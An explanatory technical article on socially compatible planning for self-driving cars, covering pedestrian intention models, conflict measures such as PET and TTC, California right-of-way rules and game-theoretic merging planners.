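# Socially compatible planning for autonomous vehicles

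## What a self-driving car must decide when people are in its way

An automated vehicle (AV) is driven by software. A robotaxi is an AV that carries paying passengers with no human driver. On city streets, AVs share the road with pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, who keep adjusting to one another and to the AV. Socially compatible planning is the part of AV engineering that deals with these interactions. It covers how the software predicts what other people will do next, how it works out who goes first, and how much it may inconvenience others to make progress.

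Suppose an AV is travelling at 8 metres per second (about 29 km/h) and is 32 metres from a crosswalk with no traffic light. A pedestrian stands at the kerb, facing the road, and a human driver follows 8 metres behind the AV. If the AV holds its speed, it will reach the crosswalk in four seconds. The pedestrian, at a normal walking pace, needs about two and a half seconds to get clear of its path. That leaves about a second and a half to spare, so some people would cross and others would wait. Traffic researchers use the term "gap acceptance" for the decision to cross or merge in the time left before the next vehicle arrives.

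The AV could stop. If it brakes at once, it needs a deceleration of only about 1 m/s², which passengers would hardly notice. If it waits until it is 12 metres away, it needs about 2.7 m/s². But the driver behind has to stop too. If that driver takes one second to react and then brakes no harder than the AV did, the 8-metre gap between the cars will be gone by the time both have stopped. Crosato, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, give cautious but unnecessary stops at intersections as a possible cause of rear-end crashes. This stop may well be unnecessary, because the pedestrian may only be waiting for a friend. The decision depends on the pedestrian's intention, meaning what that person is about to do, which no sensor measures directly.

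### Predicting first and planning second

Most AV software handles a scene like this in a fixed order. Perception turns raw sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, in this case a pedestrian at the kerb and a car behind. Prediction estimates where each of them will go over the next few seconds. The planner then chooses the AV's path and speed for those seconds, and a control module turns the choice into steering and braking. Crosato and colleagues split the planner's work into decision-making, which picks a manoeuvre such as slowing down, and path planning, which works out the detailed trajectory. *INTERACT* (2026) proposes a different arrangement but describes this order as the predominant one in systems built from separate modules.

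A predictor that runs before the planner can't account for how the car's next action will affect the pedestrian's choice. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a pedestrian steps out 90% of the time if the car slows early and 30% of the time if it holds its speed. If the predictor's training data contained both cases equally often, it will put the chance of crossing at about 60%, which is wrong either way. The planner brakes in response to this estimate, the pedestrian sees the car slowing and crosses, and the forecast appears accurate. The record of the trip doesn't show that braking raised the chance of crossing from 30% to 90%.

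The same fault is easier to see when an AV merges into dense traffic. If the AV predicts that every driver in the next lane will carry on as before, it finds no gap and waits, even though one of those drivers would have made room if the AV had begun to edge across. The extreme case is the freezing robot problem, in which a robot finds no plan safe enough and makes no progress. *Driving is a Game* (2025) attributes overly cautious driving to predicting first and then planning.

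Planning the AV's movement first and then predicting how others will respond does not solve the problem either. If the predictor assumes that people will accommodate the AV, it will forecast that a pedestrian waits whenever the AV plans to drive on, so nearly every bold plan looks safe. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes more aggressive driving when predictions take the AV's plan as given and more passive driving when they ignore it. Another option is to compute everyone's movements together, as if all road users shared one objective. The AV then relies on cooperation that the pedestrian may not give, which is why *Driving is a Game* calls such methods prone to overconfidence.

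At the crosswalk, the software seems to need to account for how the car and the pedestrian influence each other. It tries out several candidate plans, predicts the pedestrian's response to each, and chooses among the pairs of plans and responses. Engineers call a predictor or planner interaction-aware if it allows for other people reacting to what the AV does, and this two-way version is the most complete form of the idea. It also takes a lot of computation, because each candidate plan needs its own forecast of everybody nearby and the computer has to repeat the whole process as the scene changes. *INTERACT* gives this amount of computation as its reason for using a simplified version.

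### Collisions, right of way and courtesy

Even if an AV could predict pedestrians' reactions perfectly, its planner would need limits on how it uses those predictions. If holding speed reliably keeps people on the kerb, a planner designed only to minimize travel time would hold speed at every crosswalk.

A self-driving car's first constraint is to avoid collisions. No moving car has zero collision risk, so in practice engineers set a maximum risk or a minimum distance, and the planner chooses only among plans that meet this limit. Setting the limit means accepting some risk so that the car can move. Engineers make that trade-off in advance for the whole fleet, and the planner may not loosen the limit at one crosswalk because a passenger is late.

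Right of way, the legal priority of one road user over another at a given place, is a separate limit, because a car can violate it without coming close to hitting anyone. California's *Vehicle Code section 21950*, as published by Public.Law, requires a driver to yield to a pedestrian "crossing the roadway within any marked crosswalk", or within an unmarked one at an intersection. Yielding means slowing or stopping so that the pedestrian can go first. Pedestrians may not suddenly leave the kerb and move into the path of a vehicle that is close enough to be an immediate hazard, or stop traffic needlessly while in the crosswalk. Drivers still owe a duty of care to a pedestrian who breaks these rules.

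The section covers a pedestrian who is crossing but does not expressly mention one who is standing at the kerb. If the pedestrian steps off while the AV is still 32 metres away, the AV must yield. Until then the section gives no plain instruction, and the software has to work with a probability that the duty to yield is about to begin. Under neighbouring sections, according to the City of San Ramon's *Additional Vehicle Code Sections*, vehicles behind one that has stopped for a pedestrian must also stop and may not pass it. A pedestrian outside a crosswalk must yield to traffic close enough to be a hazard, so the same person would have a different legal standing ten metres further along the kerb.

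California now has a way to enforce such rules against driverless cars. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who observes an alleged traffic violation by an AV has been able to issue a notice to its manufacturer. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires the company to forward the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the behaviour as a danger to others. A company that fails to do so can lose its driverless permit.

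Courtesy means going beyond what the law requires and accepting some inconvenience to spare another road user delay or discomfort. Stopping for a pedestrian who is still on the kerb could be an example, as could letting a car merge ahead when the AV has priority. Here the planner can reasonably limit the inconvenience it accepts, perhaps delaying its passengers by two seconds but not thirty.

The planner can weigh courtesy against a faster trip because the AV is giving up its own priority and accepting the delay itself. It cannot trade away the pedestrian's priority or safety, because those belong to the pedestrian. However, when the AV stops out of courtesy, the driver behind must also stop without having agreed to it. A planner that counts only its own delay will ignore the time other people lose, which is one reason engineers try to put numerical weights on everyone's losses.

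Obeying the law and avoiding contact also do not guarantee that others will find the driving acceptable. Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians*, distinguish formal rules from social norms. If most drivers exceed the speed limit, for example, the norm is a higher speed. They retell the case of a driver who was extremely cautious at stop and yield signs and had four accidents in four years. She was legally at fault in none of them, and in three another vehicle hit her from behind. One driver is not evidence about rates, but the case shows how excessive caution can lead to a rear-end collision, which is also the risk for the AV with a car 8 metres behind it. A planner therefore also needs some assertiveness, a readiness to take a gap or go first where the law allows it or nearly allows it, though much of the dispute is about the cases that are only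 nearly legal.

### Measuring safety, delay and comfort

Crashes are too rare to show quickly how safe a single place or a new piece of software is. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008), yearly crash counts roughly follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. So a count of 100 crashes has an uncertainty of about 20 either way (two standard deviations), and an intersection that averages four crashes a year takes 25 years to produce 100. Conflicts are encounters in which two road users would risk colliding if neither changed course, and the report gives a ratio of about 20,000 conflicts to one crash. Researchers therefore count conflicts instead, although they still debate how well these counts predict crashes.

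Post-encroachment time (PET) is the number of seconds between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it. Suppose the pedestrian in the scene steps out at once and the AV holds its speed. After two and a half seconds the pedestrian clears the car's path. The AV has covered 20 of its 32 metres, so it is 12 metres away and still moving at 8 m/s:

PET = 12 m ÷ 8 m/s = 1.5 s

Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between a pedestrian leaving the vehicle's path and the vehicle reaching that spot. A PET of zero means a collision. In *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments*, Del Re, Certad and colleagues (2025) calculate PET from the vehicle's distance and speed at the moment the pedestrian leaves its path. The measured time can differ if the vehicle then changes speed. For example, an AV forecast to reach the spot in 1.5 seconds could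 take 2.0 seconds if it starts braking at 2 m/s² just as the pedestrian gets clear. A chapter on conflict measures from the National Academies Press uses "gap time" for the forecast and PET for the time that actually passes.

Time to collision (TTC) is the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their speed and direction. When one car follows another, TTC is the gap divided by the closing speed. Suppose the AV brakes hard for the pedestrian, at 4 m/s². One second later, the driver behind has not yet reacted, the AV has slowed to 4 m/s and the gap has shrunk from 8 metres to 6. The cars are closing at 4 m/s, so TTC is 1.5 seconds. If the AV had braked at 2 m/s², the gap would be 7 metres, the closing speed 2 m/s and TTC 3.5 seconds.

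The two measures identify different events. The crossing with a PET of 1.5 seconds has no TTC because the pedestrian and the car would have missed each other if both had kept their speed and direction. TTC also does not account for braking already in progress, and *HERMES* (2026), a paper on predicting traffic conflicts, lists false alarms of this kind among its limits. A car moving at 8 m/s, 12 metres from a person standing in its lane, has a TTC of 1.5 seconds even if it is already braking hard enough to stop in 11 metres.

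A near miss is an encounter without contact whose TTC or PET falls below a stated threshold. Many of the papers use "conflict" to mean much the same thing. Researchers choose different thresholds. The software described in the Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)* (2008) comes with limits of 1.5 seconds for TTC and 5.0 seconds for PET. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) treats a PET of up to 5 seconds as an interaction and only one of up to 1.2 seconds as a conflict. The encounter with the pedestrian who cleared the AV's path with 1.5 seconds to spare is therefore a near miss under the 5.0-second PET limit but not under the 1.2-second one.

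The TTC threshold strongly affects how many conflicts a study counts. In *PRISA*, Bang, Abubakr and colleagues (2026) set up a roadside monitoring system at an intersection in Chattanooga, Tennessee. From the same ten minutes of traffic, their software flagged 753 TTC conflicts with a threshold of 1.0 second and 1,553 with a threshold of 2.0 seconds. The unit of counting matters as much as the threshold. The software counted every video-like frame in which a pair of vehicles was too close, so at 1.5 seconds, 257 pairs produced 1,190 flagged instances. Near-miss rates can therefore be compared within a study, where the threshold, sensors and counting rule stay the same, but not between studies.

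Delay is how much longer a trip takes than it would unobstructed. If the AV brakes to a stop at 2 m/s², waits three seconds and accelerates again at the same rate, it takes 11 seconds to cover 32 metres that would otherwise have taken 4 seconds, so it is delayed by 7 seconds. The driver behind is delayed by about as much. If the AV does not stop, the pedestrian waits a little over six seconds for both cars to pass. Experiments with pedestrians usually record this waiting time directly, along with the gap a person accepted and the time they took to cross, as *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026) describes.

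Researchers assess comfort through physical measures, such as deceleration and jerk, and through people's own reports. Deceleration is how quickly the car loses speed, and jerk is how quickly the deceleration changes. Building up to a deceleration of 2 m/s² over one second gives a jerk of 2 m/s³, which feels like easing to a halt. Doing it in a fifth of a second gives 10 m/s³, which throws passengers against their seat belts. Hard braking is also a safety signal, and the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds such events to the data that companies must report. These figures don't measure whether the pedestrian felt safe in front of the car, so researchers use questionnaire ratings for that. Rasouli and Tsotsos note that the answers can be biased or dishonest, and that people may not accurately recall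 a particular moment in traffic.

Recordings of human traffic show what people do when nobody has given them a task. In simulation, researchers can rerun the same crossing with a different planner, and experiments with participants can isolate how people respond to one change in a car's behaviour. Crash statistics measure harm on public roads. Filmed and reported encounters with robotaxis can reveal kinds of problems that nobody had thought to count, but not how often they occur.

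## Models of what a pedestrian or driver intends

A planner needs to estimate the probability of what other people will do, such as whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step out or a driver in the next lane will make room. The oldest method compares the time a pedestrian has to cross with the time the crossing takes. Engineers can also infer the probability from a person's behaviour, train a neural network on recordings, or simulate a pedestrian with human eyesight and reflexes. These methods overlap, and they fail in different situations.

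### Accepting or refusing a gap

The simplest gap-acceptance model predicts that a pedestrian will cross if the time until the car arrives is longer than a fixed threshold, called the critical gap. Suppose a car is 40 metres from a pedestrian and travelling at 30 km/h, or 8.33 m/s. It will arrive in 4.8 seconds. The lane is 3.5 metres wide, so a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s needs 2.5 seconds to cross it and has 2.3 seconds to spare. If engineers set the threshold at the crossing time plus a margin of two seconds, the model predicts that the pedestrian will cross, but if they use a margin of three seconds, it predicts that the pedestrian will wait.

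Real people don't share a threshold. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018) puts the average accepted gap between 3 and 7 seconds. Older pedestrians are more cautious about gaps, according to Rasouli and Tsotsos, and people crossing in a group often accept shorter ones. Many researchers therefore replace the threshold with a probability, using the logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−V))

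Here V is a score that adds up whatever makes crossing attractive. A score of 0 gives a 50% chance of crossing, a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of −2 gives 12%.

The obvious thing to put into V is the time gap, but that misses an odd fact about people. When two cars are the same number of seconds away, pedestrians are more willing to cross in front of the faster one. Tian, Markkula and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic*, explain this by looming, the growth of the car's image in the pedestrian's eye. For a car of width w at distance Z and speed v, the visual angle θ grows at the rate

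θ̇ = wv / (Z² + w²/4)

Sixty people in a walk-in simulator were asked to cross between two cars if they felt safe. The cars were 2 to 5 seconds apart and travelled at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The fitted score was V = −2.14 ln θ̇ − 9.95, where θ̇ is the rate at which the approaching car's image grows. For the car in the example above, travelling at 30 km/h and 4.8 seconds away, a width of 1.95 metres gives a θ̇ of about 0.010 radians per second and a 47% chance of crossing. This is an extrapolation, since 30 km/h is below the speeds in the experiment. A car doing 50 km/h that is also 4.8 seconds away is 67 metres off, so its image grows more slowly. It therefore looks less threatening, and the chance of crossing rises to 72%, even though the faster car would do more harm in a collision.

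Earlier gaps also affect whether a pedestrian crosses. In a second experiment, participants faced a stream of cars. In one sequence with three 3-second gaps in a row, acceptance fell from 27.9% for the first gap to 10.5% for the second and 8.1% for the third. Tian and colleagues modeled this by lowering the score for a gap that looked no safer than one the person had already refused, and lowering it again if the next gap looked better. Part of the drop may have occurred because the bolder participants had already crossed.

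All of this assumes that the car holds its speed. For a car that is already slowing, looming is a poor guide, because the image keeps growing until just before the car stops. Tian, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Interacting with Yielding Vehicles*, add a second visual cue. Dividing the visual angle by its growth rate gives τ, which approximates the time until the car arrives. For a car at distance Z and speed v that is braking at d, τ changes at the rate

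τ̇ = Zd/v² − 1

At constant speed, τ̇ is −1. When τ̇ is −0.5 or above, the current braking is enough to stop the car before it reaches the pedestrian. The car in the example must brake at 0.87 m/s² to reach −0.5. If it brakes at 1.5 m/s², τ̇ is about −0.14 and the car will stop well short of the pedestrian.

In their model, the pedestrian first decides quickly whether to cross, based only on looming. A pedestrian who refuses the gap waits until τ̇ passes −0.5, then reconsiders at short intervals. The chance of crossing at each interval rises with τ̇ and reaches 100% when the car is stationary. This produces the two peaks in crossing times that researchers see when cars yield. Some people cross at once, others cross when the car has nearly stopped, and few cross in between.

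*Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians' crossing decisions* (Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 30 people. Early crossers behaved the same whether or not the car was braking, but more of the late crossers went before the car had stopped if it had begun to brake early. The participants also watched short clips and judged whether the car was stopping for them. When it held a steady 25 km/h from six seconds away, nearly 90% at first thought it was stopping. An AV that approaches slowly with no plan to yield can therefore make pedestrians think it will stop.

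A gap-acceptance model takes so little compute that a planner can run it many times a second. Varga, Brand and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving*, put one inside the planner. They take the car's arrival time, subtract the time the pedestrian needs to reach the car's path, and feed the difference into a logistic function with one adjustable number, c, for caution. In the running example, the pedestrian needs 1.25 seconds to reach the middle of the lane, so the difference is 3.55 seconds. The predicted chance of crossing is 63% if c is 3 and 19% if c is 5. With c at 3, slowing the car to 6 m/s raises the predicted chance to 92%, so the planner can account for how the car's speed affects the pedestrian's decision.

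The model multiplies the pedestrian's normal walking speed by the probability of crossing, so it represents a 63% chance of crossing as a person walking at 63% of normal speed. Real pedestrians mostly either walk or stand still, so a plan based on the average of the two may not suit either case.

A more basic problem with gap-acceptance models is that they assume the pedestrian wants to cross. A pedestrian who is waiting for a friend will not take a ten-second gap, and the car's speed and distance do not explain why.

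### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Bayesian inference deals with that uncertainty by starting from a prior probability and revising it with each new observation. Suppose that 30% of the people who stand at a certain kerb are about to cross. The AV sees one of them turn their head towards the traffic. Suppose also that 80% of people who are about to cross do this, and 40% of people who are just waiting. (All these figures are illustrative.) Out of 100 people, 24 turn their heads and cross, while 28 turn their heads and wait. The revised probability is

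0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 = 0.46

The next update starts from 0.46 instead of 0.3. If the person now moves to the edge of the kerb, and people about to cross do that three times as often as others, the probability of crossing rises to 0.72. This update treats the two signs as independent. If people who turn their heads usually shuffle forward as well, it counts much of the same evidence twice, and the resulting probability is too high.

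The case where the person doesn't look is more worrying. With the same figures, the absence of a head turn lowers the estimated chance of crossing from 30% to 12.5%. That's correct on average, but a pedestrian who steps out while reading a phone doesn't look either. Rasouli and Tsotsos report that most pedestrians pay attention before crossing, but that people distracted by electronics are more likely to miss what is around them, and that members of a group sometimes don't check for traffic at all. A model with only two categories, crossing and waiting, will rate these people as likely to wait just when the AV most needs to be careful. Adding a third category for distracted crossers helps if engineers have enough examples to estimate how they behave.

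Intentions also change. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb may have had no plan to cross until the AV slowed down. A Bayesian model can allow for this by including a probability that a waiting pedestrian decides to cross between observations. The model is interaction-aware only if that probability depends on what the AV does.

For drivers, engineers often get these probabilities from a model of what the driver wants. The noisily rational driver usually picks the action with the highest reward, but sometimes picks another, and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The probability of an action a is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

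P(a) ∝ e^(βR(a))

The number β sets how consistently the driver chooses the option with the lower penalty. Suppose an AV starts to edge into the next lane. The driver there gets a penalty of 1 point for making room, due to lost time, or 2 points for closing the gap, due to risk. The driver makes room 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1, and over 99% when β is 5.

The same formula lets the AV learn about a particular driver. For a hurried driver, the two costs are swapped, so the chance of making room is 27%. If the AV initially considers both types equally likely and the driver eases off, the probability that the driver is patient rises from 50% to 73%. The AV can also seek such evidence by edging over slightly and watching the response, as human drivers do.

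Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the rewards from recorded driving, assuming that drivers did roughly what they preferred. The researcher first lists the features that might matter, such as progress, distance to other cars and hard braking, and gives each an adjustable weight. The total reward of a manoeuvre is the weighted sum of its features. A program then adjusts the weights until the recorded manoeuvres become as probable as possible under the exponential rule. If the model's simulated drivers brake hard more often than the recorded ones, the program increases the penalty for hard braking and repeats the simulation. With only two options, the difference in reward can be calculated directly. If 73 of 100 recorded drivers made room, the difference is ln(73/27), or about 1, with β set to 1. Crosato and colleagues describe a version that learns from recordings of an intersection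 and simulates drivers and pedestrians together.

A driver with strong preferences and erratic behaviour can produce the same recordings as one with weak preferences and steady behaviour, because only β times the reward affects the probabilities. A missing feature is a bigger problem. If the drivers made room because the light ahead was red, a model that doesn't include the light will represent them as generous. The exponential rule is also sensitive to how the engineer lists the options. If the list has ten slightly different ways to brake and one way to continue, all with equal reward, the rule gives braking a 91% probability.

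The rule treats departures from the best action as random, but errors of perception can be systematic. The pedestrians who preferred the gap in front of a faster car all erred in the same direction. A program that knows only the true speeds and time gaps might mistake this error for a preference for faster cars.

### What neural networks predict

A neural trajectory predictor learns from recordings to predict the likely paths of nearby road users over the next few seconds, without anyone having to specify what those people want. It takes in their recent movements, usually with a map, and often outputs several paths per person with a probability for each. Crosato and colleagues describe one pedestrian predictor that uses past positions, head orientation and the distance to the approaching vehicle. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues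 (2026) list body pose and the surrounding scene among the inputs of such networks, and note that some recent systems use language models to interpret the scene.

Other researchers keep part of the older structure. *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (2026) combines a logistic choice model with machine learning and fits the combined model to encounters away from intersections. The inputs include looming, relative speed and the distance left to walk. Danger ahead of pedestrians and danger behind them had opposite effects on their movements, a difference that a single time gap would not capture. The model's predictions were only moderately accurate, and accuracy on recorded traffic does not establish that a model is useful to a planner.

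For a planner, it matters a great deal which probability the network outputs. In the previous section's example, where slowing down made the pedestrian more likely to cross, 100 recorded encounters would divide like this:

| | Pedestrian crosses | Pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car slows | 45 | 5 |
| Car holds its speed | 15 | 35 |

A marginal prediction covers one road user at a time and averages over what the others might do. Here it gives 60%, which matches neither row of the table. Marginal predictions can also be inconsistent with one another. If two drivers are each 50% likely to take the same space, multiplying the probabilities gives a 25% chance that both will, but in practice one nearly always holds back.

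A joint prediction assigns a probability to each combination of actions, such as the four in the table, so it can learn that the two drivers rarely go at the same time. But it also predicts the AV's own behaviour, as though a typical human were driving. The most common combination in the table is a car that slows and a pedestrian who crosses. This shows what usually happens at this crosswalk, but not what would happen if the AV did something else.

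A conditional prediction forecasts what other road users will do given a particular plan for the AV. It uses one row of the table at a time, so the chance of crossing is 30% if the car holds its speed and 90% if it slows. Of these predictions, only the conditional one gives the planner an estimate of what others will do if the AV goes.

A network trained on recorded traffic can mispredict how pedestrians will respond to an AV, because human drivers hold their speed more often when they can see that the pedestrian isn't going to cross. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the people at a kerb want to cross, and that drivers hold their speed for 20% of those people and for 80% of the others. Of the people who want to cross, 40% step out even in front of a car that holds its speed, while people who don't want to cross never step out. Among the recorded cars that held their speed, 8% met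 a pedestrian stepping out, but an AV that held its speed for everyone would meet one 20% of the time. The network learns that pedestrians rarely step out when cars hold their speed, and a planner that treats this as cause and effect will drive too boldly.

This may help explain the aggressive driving that *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* describes in planners that use conditional predictions. The error shrinks if the network's input includes whatever the human drivers saw, such as a pedestrian's glance or wave. Engineers can also test for it by having the AV vary its behaviour in a simulator, but the simulated pedestrians have to react as real ones would.

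### Simulating human limits

A simulated pedestrian with perfect information is a poor model of a real one. In *Modeling human road crossing decisions as reward maximization with visual perception limitations* (2023), such a pedestrian crossed in the shortest possible time and never had a collision. With limited eyesight, it chose gaps in traffic more like a person would.

In *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) modelled a pedestrian deciding when to cross in front of a single approaching car. The simulated pedestrian judges the car's distance from its angle below the horizon, which it perceives with random error. For someone with eyes 1.6 metres above the ground, an error of a tenth of a degree shifts the estimated distance by less than 2 metres for a car 40 metres away, but by more than 6 metres for one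 80 metres away. The model also includes an aversion to looming, the growth of the car's image as it approaches. It learns when to cross through reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error with rewards for crossing safely and penalties for collisions and delay. The designer chooses these rewards, whereas inverse reinforcement learning estimates them from behaviour.

The model reproduced the preference for gaps in front of faster cars. The paper suggests that this apparent bias may be a sensible adaptation to uncertain eyesight. It also fits the amount of visual error and the dislike of looming separately for each of 20 people who had made the same decisions in virtual reality.

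The model from Wang, Ebel, Wintersberger and Oulasvirta, published in September 2026, covers the whole crossing, over several lanes of moving traffic. It is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the simulated pedestrian acts step by step without knowing the true state of the traffic. The pedestrian observes only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, up to 70 metres away. A filter estimates each vehicle's position, speed and acceleration from noisy distances. The pedestrian also knows how long it has been trying to cross, which lane it is in and how far it has to go.

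Every 0.3 seconds, the modelled pedestrian chooses to stop, walk at 1.2 m/s, run at 3 m/s or step back at 2 m/s. A change of action takes effect after an average delay of 0.35 seconds. The pedestrian gains 40 points for reaching the other side and up to 5 for progress along the way. It loses 120 points for a collision, 3 for coming within 3 metres of a vehicle and 0.2 for each second. Running and stepping back also carry small penalties.

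The simulated pedestrian was trained in CARLA, an open driving simulator, at randomly chosen crosswalks among 35 to 45 vehicles. The cars were set not to yield to pedestrians, so that it couldn't rely on them to give way, but they still slowed for traffic lights and congestion. Its behavior was then checked for ten patterns that earlier research had found in people.

| Pattern in people | Result for the simulated pedestrian |
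|---|---|
| Hesitate more in dense traffic | Odds rose 11.7-fold with each of two steps up in density |
| Accept smaller gaps after a long wait | Eventually took a gap it had first refused |
| Accept longer time gaps more often | Same direction |
| Prefer the faster car at equal time gaps | Same direction |
| Cross sooner before a yielding car that approaches slowly | Same direction |
| Cross sooner if the yielding car stops further away | Same direction |
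| Turn back more often in dense traffic | Odds rose 2.8-fold per step |
| Run or step back from danger | Odds of stepping back rose 2.3-fold per step, of running only 1.1-fold |
| Cross in one go in light traffic, lane by lane in dense traffic | Odds of going lane by lane rose 2.3-fold per step |

The last row counts as two of the ten, although one is the reverse of the other. The evidence for running is weak, since a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The model's gap and yielding decisions are compared with human data from the 2024 paper. The directions agree but the exact timing doesn't, partly because the pedestrians start from different positions and the simulated cars don't hold a perfectly steady speed. In the human data, the preference for the faster car was not statistically significant in the share of gaps that people accepted, though it did show in how soon they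 crossed at one of the time gaps.

The result for impatience is the least convincing. The pedestrian was offered the same gap repeatedly, and the plot shows the share of trials in which it had accepted one so far, which can only rise. A pedestrian with a constant 10% chance of accepting each gap would have taken one by the fifth offer in 41% of trials, without becoming any less patient. The finding that people cross more riskily after longer waits is also disputed. Tian and colleagues cite a review that found too little evidence for a consistent link, and other work in which the people who waited were more cautious.

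The model doesn't cover responses to traffic signals, crossing away from crosswalks or interactions with other pedestrians. It also leaves out following a driver's gaze and reasoning about what a parked van might be hiding. Unlike in the 2024 paper, the model hasn't been fitted to individuals.

The model's pedestrian is hit far too often. Over 10,000 attempts, it crossed successfully in 82.3%, never got across in 10.2% and was hit in 7.5%. Somebody who crossed the road twice a day at that risk would be hit about once a week. CARLA's standard pedestrian did much worse and was hit in 23.3% of attempts. On a map that the model hadn't trained on, its pedestrian was hit in 9.5% of attempts, and further training there reduced this to 8.2%.

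The rewards may be part of the reason. The modeled pedestrian loses 2 points for waiting ten seconds, and a collision scores 160 points less than a safe crossing. If we ignore the smaller rewards, the pedestrian gains by accepting a collision risk of up to 1 in 80 to save ten seconds, which few real people would do. The training method also values later rewards less than immediate ones, which further encourages the pedestrian to hurry.

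Even so, with a modelled pedestrian like this, an AV developer can change only the car's speed and watch how the pedestrian responds. Recordings don't allow this, and the habits of past human drivers can distort comparisons made from them. The model is therefore useful for testing planners, but a planner that learns from it may learn to expect people who will risk their lives to save ten seconds.

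## Game theory for deciding who goes first

An AV can have a good model of every pedestrian around it and still get stuck. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studied the freezing robot problem, in which a robot in a crowd stops or makes needless detours because its planner rates every way forward as unsafe. Other researchers had tried to solve it by forecasting each person's path more accurately or by artificially limiting the uncertainty in those forecasts. Trautman and Krause argued that both approaches largely missed the cause of the problem.

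Suppose a robot 70 centimetres wide is in a corridor, and people are walking towards it with half-metre gaps between one person and the next. Even with perfect predictions of where each person would walk in its absence, the robot would find no way through. In practice people shift a little to let one another pass, which Trautman and Krause call joint collision avoidance. Their planner predicts everyone's movements together, including the robot's, so it can find paths that exist only because people make room. On recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building, it did about as well as the pedestrians or better. A method that only reduced the uncertainty in its predictions was still far too cautious.

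That solution relies on people being willing to make room. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) considers what happens when they have no reason to. Crossing in front of a human driver is a mild version of the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. The pedestrian often waits because the driver might be drunk or distracted. An AV removes that doubt, and according to Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, pedestrians could cross "with impunity" wherever the car has enough distance to brake, and cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane. Millard-Ball thinks this could encourage neighbourhoods built around walking. According to UC Santa Cruz, he also thinks it could slow AVs in city traffic enough to hold back their adoption.

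The argument assumes that pedestrians can recognise AVs. The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* cites Millard-Ball's own paper for the caveat that people who can't tell which cars have human drivers may keep waiting. Visible sensors on a robotaxi's roof make that less likely. Some early evidence suggests that people do take advantage of AVs that stop for them. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) describes trials of an automated minibus in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Once local people learned that it stopped for any obstacle, pedestrians and drivers regularly pushed in front of it, sometimes just for fun. They may not treat a robotaxi that brakes later the same way.

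In both kinds of freezing, the AV needs a model of how people's choices depend on its own. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions that depend on each other.

### Leaders, followers and equilibria

Suppose an AV wants to merge in front of a human driver. The losses below are invented and given in seconds, with hard braking counted as 10 seconds.

| | Driver makes room | Driver closes the gap |
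|---|---|---|
| AV merges | AV loses 0, driver loses 1 | AV loses 10, driver loses 10 |
| AV waits | AV loses 3, driver loses 1 | AV loses 3, driver loses 0 |

In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, the AV chooses first and the driver responds. If the AV merges, the driver does best by making room, which loses 1 second instead of 10. If the AV waits, the driver closes the gap. The AV expects a loss of 0 from merging and 3 from waiting, so it merges.

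A real planner chooses among continuous trajectories, not two options. Burger, Fischer and colleagues, in *Interaction-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles using Bi-level Optimization*, write the problem in two lines, given here with A for the AV and H for the human driver:

ξ_H*(ξ_A) = argmin J_H(ξ_H, ξ_A), over all driver trajectories ξ_H

ξ_A* = argmin J_A(ξ_A, ξ_H*(ξ_A)), over all AV trajectories ξ_A

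J is a cost, and "argmin" means the choice that makes it smallest. The first line gives the driver's best response to any trajectory of the AV. The second gives the AV trajectory with the lowest cost to the AV, given the driver's response.

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner that works in this way, using a driver model learned by inverse reinforcement learning. The AV merged in front of drivers to slow them down, blocked two lanes to make a driver move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get the other driver to go first. It backed up because that was the best-scoring way to change what the driver did, not because anyone had programmed it as a signal. A study with human drivers suggested that such manoeuvres could work.

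The weak point of the leader-follower model is its assumption that the human driver knows the AV's whole trajectory, which the driver would have to see in advance or guess correctly. Burger and colleagues defend this assumption for short periods, but their own planner looks six seconds ahead. Their simulations also show how the AV can use its position as leader. When they rewarded the AV for slowing the other car from 10 to 7.5 m/s, it moved in front and braked. When the AV's objective included only its own costs and the other driver wanted to go at 15 m/s, the AV cut in immediately and the other driver had to brake. Burger and colleagues add courtesy terms to the objective to restrain this behavior.

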